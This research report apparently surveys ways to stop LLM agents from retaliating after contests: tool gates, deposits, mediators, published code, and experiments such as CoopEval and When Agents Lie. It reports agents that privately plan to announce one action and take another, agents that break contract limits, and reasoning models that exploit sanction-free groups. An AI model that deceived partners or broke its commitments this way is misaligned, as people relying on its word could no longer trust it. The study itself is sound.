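An LLM agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things like send a payment or delete a file. The simplest way to commit an agent not to punish is to remove the tool it would use to do so. If the agent's own operator removes it, the opponent has to trust that operator. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead describes a gate, called an Airlock, run by a third party that both sides trust. Both sides sign a formal contract, and the gate carries out an agent's tool call only after checking a proof that the contract allows it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent reasons,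 so it holds for malicious agents too.

The gate could apply a binding probability by making a random draw after the contest. Both sides can check the draw if they produce it together. For p = 0.7, each agent secretly picks a number from 0 to 99 before the contest. It combines the number with some random text and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, which hides the number but would expose any later change. After the contest, the agents reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. The commitment binds if the result is below 70. If either agent picks at random, the other can't steer the result. An agent that dislikes the result might refuse to reveal its number, so a refusal has to count against it. The commitment therefore binds if the loser refuses and lapses if the winner does.

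The gate controls only calls that pass through it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* develops the method for one agent under one contract, so a copy of the agent or a sub-agent it starts elsewhere might still punish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes a similar problem with reputation, which fails if agents can return under a new identity. The contract may also forbid too little. If it blocks a "punish" function but allows general file access, the agent can still delete the winner's work.

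An operator can defeat the gate by changing the contract, though not by changing the agent's instructions. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a system in which a contract lists what the agent may do and a log records when somebody revokes it. Revocation leaves earlier actions valid. If an operator could revoke the contract just after a loss and issue a broader one, that would free the agent to punish just when the commitment mattered. The contract would therefore have to be irrevocable until the chance to punish had passed.

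An operator might also swap the model behind the agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) ties an agent's credentials to its model and tools, and detects a swap by rerunning recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. This check happens afterward, so the agent may already have punished another agent.

Even a perfectly enforced commitment may not be worth making. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies "disarmament", in which one or both players commit not to use certain actions and others can verify afterwards that they kept to it. Deciding whether a game has a disarmament that safely benefits everyone is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in all cases. The four-stage game is small enough to avoid this difficulty, but agents with hundreds of tools could face it.

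### Putting a deposit at risk

An agent that puts down a deposit can still punish, but it loses the money if it does. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold money and release it only under conditions written in its code. The contract is meant to replace the courts, since nobody can sue an agent. It also addresses Schelling's worry that a player might persuade whoever holds the deposit to give it back. The program can easily detect punishment that is a move within the program itself, but if the agent punishes by sabotaging a server, somebody has to report it.

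A penalty that applies with probability p differs from a commitment that binds with probability p. Suppose hurting the winner is worth 12 points to an angry loser, after subtracting the points spent on punishing, and the deposit is 20 points. If the contract seizes the deposit 80% of the time, the loser would lose 16 points on average by punishing, and so never punishes. At 50%, the average loss is 10 points, and the loser always punishes. The contract could block half of the punishments only if it drew at random whether the penalty applies, announced the result before the loser decided, and held a large enough deposit.

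A deposit also has no effect on an agent whose goal doesn't include the money. An agent told to finish ahead of its rival might punish the rival anyway and let its operator lose the deposit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time as another option, which might matter more to an agent that needs the time for its own task.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

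A mediator makes choices for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. In the four-stage game, the plan could create a conditional commitment by blocking punishment with probability p if both players have delegated, and otherwise leaving the loser free to choose.

Once both agents had delegated, the platform that runs the game would enforce the plan by accepting punishment decisions only from the mediator. The mediator could use the same joint draw as the gate. This fails if the mediator's operator changes the plan, or if an agent can punish through a second account that has not delegated.

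### Publishing the source code

An agent can also commit by showing the other side the program that will act for it. In the games studied in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code before acting. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by replacing its program.

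A standard example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit it get 3 points each. A player who submits any other program against it gets at most 1, because it defects. A similar program for the four-stage game could stay peaceful and renounce punishment against an identical program. The host would enforce the commitment by running only the submitted code. To make a probability binding, the code could use a random number drawn after both programs are submitted, from a public source that neither side controls.

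Requiring identical code is fragile, because even an extra space makes two programs different. Analyzing the other program's behavior is also difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which such analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The paper instead has players write their strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret. This removes the need for an exact match, but the model may misread the strategy.

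An opponent may also learn very little from an LLM agent's source code. If the program sends the situation to a model and carries out the answer, the agent's behavior depends on the model's parameters, which the opponent probably can't interpret. For the opponent to verify a rule against punishing, the rule would have to be in ordinary code outside the model.

All four devices could also enforce threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation. An agent that can prove it won't retaliate could use the same method to prove that it will, unless the platform offers only commitments not to punish.

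### Contracts and mediators in experiments

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among LLM agents. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and all were instructed to maximize their own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

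With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. With reputation, players changed partners but saw each new partner's recent history. In one version, they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation or contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, a vote selected one, and agents then decided whether to use it. The contracts moved points between players depending on their actions.

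In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
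| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, so the differences depend on how well the models used each one. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts may be easier to understand because they make the changed incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's history. Tewolde also cautions that other versions of these mechanisms could rank differently.

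Some models did much better than others under contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than full cooperation yields, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Contracts can only move points from one player to another, so an agent may accept terms that mainly benefit its partner. An agent offered a commitment not to punish might also give up protection it needed.

These agents could propose and accept binding contracts, and a contract that made punishers compensate their targets would be a commitment not to punish. But none of the games included a contest or a punishment stage, and the correlations Teo measured showed little sign of retaliation that such a contract could prevent.

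Agents may also find it harder to agree once one of them has won. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had agents write their own contracts in a bargaining task and found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings. A contest puts two identical players in unequal positions, which is a reason to offer the commitment beforehand.

### Earlier experiments with penalties

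In an earlier study of contracts between LLM agents, *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose a penalty for uncooperative behavior, to be paid to the other players. The agents chose its size and voted on whether to accept it. Contracts tripled total rewards in a prisoner's dilemma and raised them by 40% in a public goods game and 33% in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster if agents leave some apples nearby unpicked. The researchers ran each of the first two games ten times and each version of Harvest five times. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, supported the project.

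These agents chose how strong their commitment would be by setting the size of a penalty, not a probability, and they could still break it. Flashbots' *FRP-38*, a summary of the project, reports several cases in which GPT-4 agents accepted limits on picking apples, then exceeded them and paid the penalty. Agents running GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 declined contracts more often. Similarly, an agent might sign a commitment not to punish, retaliate anyway and lose its deposit. The share of agents that sign might also depend mostly on the model.

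In another version of Harvest, only half of the agents could use contracts. Those agents earned more, while the others picked apples more aggressively, even when they knew how the contracts worked. Partial sign-up could therefore make agents without contracts more aggressive, but the excluded agents couldn't sign, so the result doesn't show how agents behave after declining.

### Returning the gains from an attack

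A formal remedy can make private retaliation less necessary. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tested this in a simulated fishery, where one greedy outsider collapsed the fish stock within two or three rounds. Informal pressure, such as criticism from the other agents, did not prevent this. When a majority vote could immediately return an agent's catch to the shared pool, results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four model families, with eight random seeds. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

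Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. This suggests that some agents can use informal pressure, but a platform with many kinds of agents can't depend on it.

The vote punished the offender, so it is closer to the opposite of a commitment not to punish, but it could still complement one. If a platform reverses an attacker's gains, victims give up less by renouncing retaliation. Human buyers also retaliated less when they could claim damages. But a vote would not help with a loser who is angry about losing a fair contest, because the winner has taken nothing that should be returned.

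The design of *From Apology to Action* (2026) could test a voluntary version. After a predetermined outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that apologizes can increase its own penalty to reduce its opponent's. Both agents then choose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a contest, the winner could similarly offer the loser compensation before the loser decides whether to punish.

### Choosing to go without punishment

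In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, AI agents could join a group without sanctions, which is the closest they have come to voluntarily giving up punishment. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models systematically chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

This selection effect differs from the one in the earlier worked example, where peaceable players were the most likely to sign. Agents that joined the group without sanctions could not punish others or be punished themselves, which made the group attractive to free riders. A commitment that binds only the player who makes it does not protect that player from punishment. If a platform offered a mutual ban on punishment, agents that planned to behave badly might be the most eager to accept it. The experiment had no contest and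 did not measure whether agents in either group wanted revenge, so it cannot show whether the choice reduced retaliation.

The theory in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy to test language models, suggests another drawback of mutual restraint. Players earn more points by disbanding their armies early, but one of them could then rebuild and seize the others' territory. Early disarmament is stable only if the others can join forces to punish that player. A commitment that ruled out this punishment could discourage disarmament, although a ban on hurting the winner after a settled contest would not necessarily prevent it.

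### Announcements that nothing enforces

Agents can also simply announce what they will do, as Anthropic's agents did when they agreed to hold a tournament. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to such announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Each of 126 combinations of game and group was run 20 times. The table gives examples of how often agents didn't do what they had announced, in groups where all five agents used the same model.

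| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |

In the cases where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its choice. The prompt for the final choice also repeated the agent's plan, which may have encouraged the agent to follow it.

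Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the 3 points they would earn if everyone always ordered the cheap meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they did so by ordering the expensive meal, and they earned 2 points each.

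When different models played the Diner's Dilemma together, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while each of the others earned 2.37. Among Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent behaved as if announcements were binding, but the other agents treated them as non-binding. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after hearing everyone else, made it worse off.

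Honest agents did not always cooperate. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive meal and ordered it, earning 2 points each.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents would break a promise not to retaliate, because an agent gains points by ordering the expensive meal but loses points by retaliating. The results from mixed groups are more relevant, because the same promise might make one opponent fight harder for the prize and have no effect on another.

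### What a single word can do

Announcements are more useful when agents want to coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt. Each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag, but if anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3% when each agent could first broadcast one word, most often "stag".

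The true effect may have been larger. In groups with two pairs of related models, agents that could communicate averaged exactly 30 points over what the paper describes as three rounds, which requires everyone to hunt the stag every time. Yet the reported cooperation rate for these groups is 50%. If the calculation counted each message as an uncooperative move, 50% would be the maximum, and 48.3% would mean nearly full cooperation.

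An agent that plans to hunt the stag needs the others to hunt it too, so it has good reason to be honest about its plan. An agent that promises not to retaliate doesn't have that reason. The result shows that these models can use a simple signal, but not that they would keep a promise after losing.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested one-word messages in a public goods game with punishment, which is closer to this report's question. With these messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They concluded that agents who signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

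However, the games with messages may have been shorter. In a version that multiplied contributions by four, agents with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each. At full contribution, each agent earns 80 tokens per round, so 480 tokens corresponds to six rounds, not the stated ten. If the games with messages in the first version also lasted six rounds, average earnings rose from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens per round, and losses to punishment stayed at about 7.3. If they lasted ten, those losses more than doubled, to 15.8 per round. Without knowing the number of rounds, we can't tell whether messages increased punishment.

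Messages also seem to reduce attacks made out of fear. In the repeated security dilemma of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 42.5% of games ended in conflict when agents could send public messages, compared with 65% in what was apparently the baseline. Simultaneous attacks became less common, and most of the remaining conflicts were one-sided. One would expect this pattern if messages reassure frightened agents but do not stop those that attack for gain. The messages were not promises to give up retaliation, and agents could still attack after sending them.

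### Why many runs may amount to few observations

Experiments with AI agents can produce very large samples from only a few models. Shi and colleagues recorded about 126,000 agent-rounds using three models, and Tewolde and colleagues recorded more than 50,000 decisions using five, one of them in two settings. Running the same model again is more like asking one person the same question many times than like recruiting new participants.

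Repeated runs can show precisely how one model responds to one prompt, as long as the runs vary. Yan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Their runs still differed, perhaps because a random draw decided who could propose a contract. But ten such runs may contain much less information than ten independent groups of people would.

Runs reveal less about AI agents in general. If an experimenter runs each model m times, a standard formula for the effective number of observations is

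total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between models. Suppose six models each play 100 times and half of the variation lies between them. The 600 runs then provide about as much information about other models as 600 / 50.5, or roughly 12, independent observations. Different prompts create the same problem, because a result from one wording may not hold for another.

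Agents in the same game influence one another, so the 126,000 agent-rounds, which came from 2,520 separate trials, are not independent. Related models may behave alike even without influencing one another. In the stag hunt without messages, groups with two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time, while groups of four unrelated models never cooperated. An experiment in which copies of one model face each other could therefore make a commitment look more effective than it would be between agents from different developers.

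Copying agents also lets an experimenter measure a commitment's effect when every copy of a model signs it, leaving no non-signers for comparison. The experimenter can save an agent's state just before the commitment takes effect, then run one copy with the commitment and another without it. The second copy would show what the same signer would have done if it were still free to punish, which nobody can observe directly in a person. The experimenter would still need to test many models, prompts and opponents to learn whether the result holds more widely.
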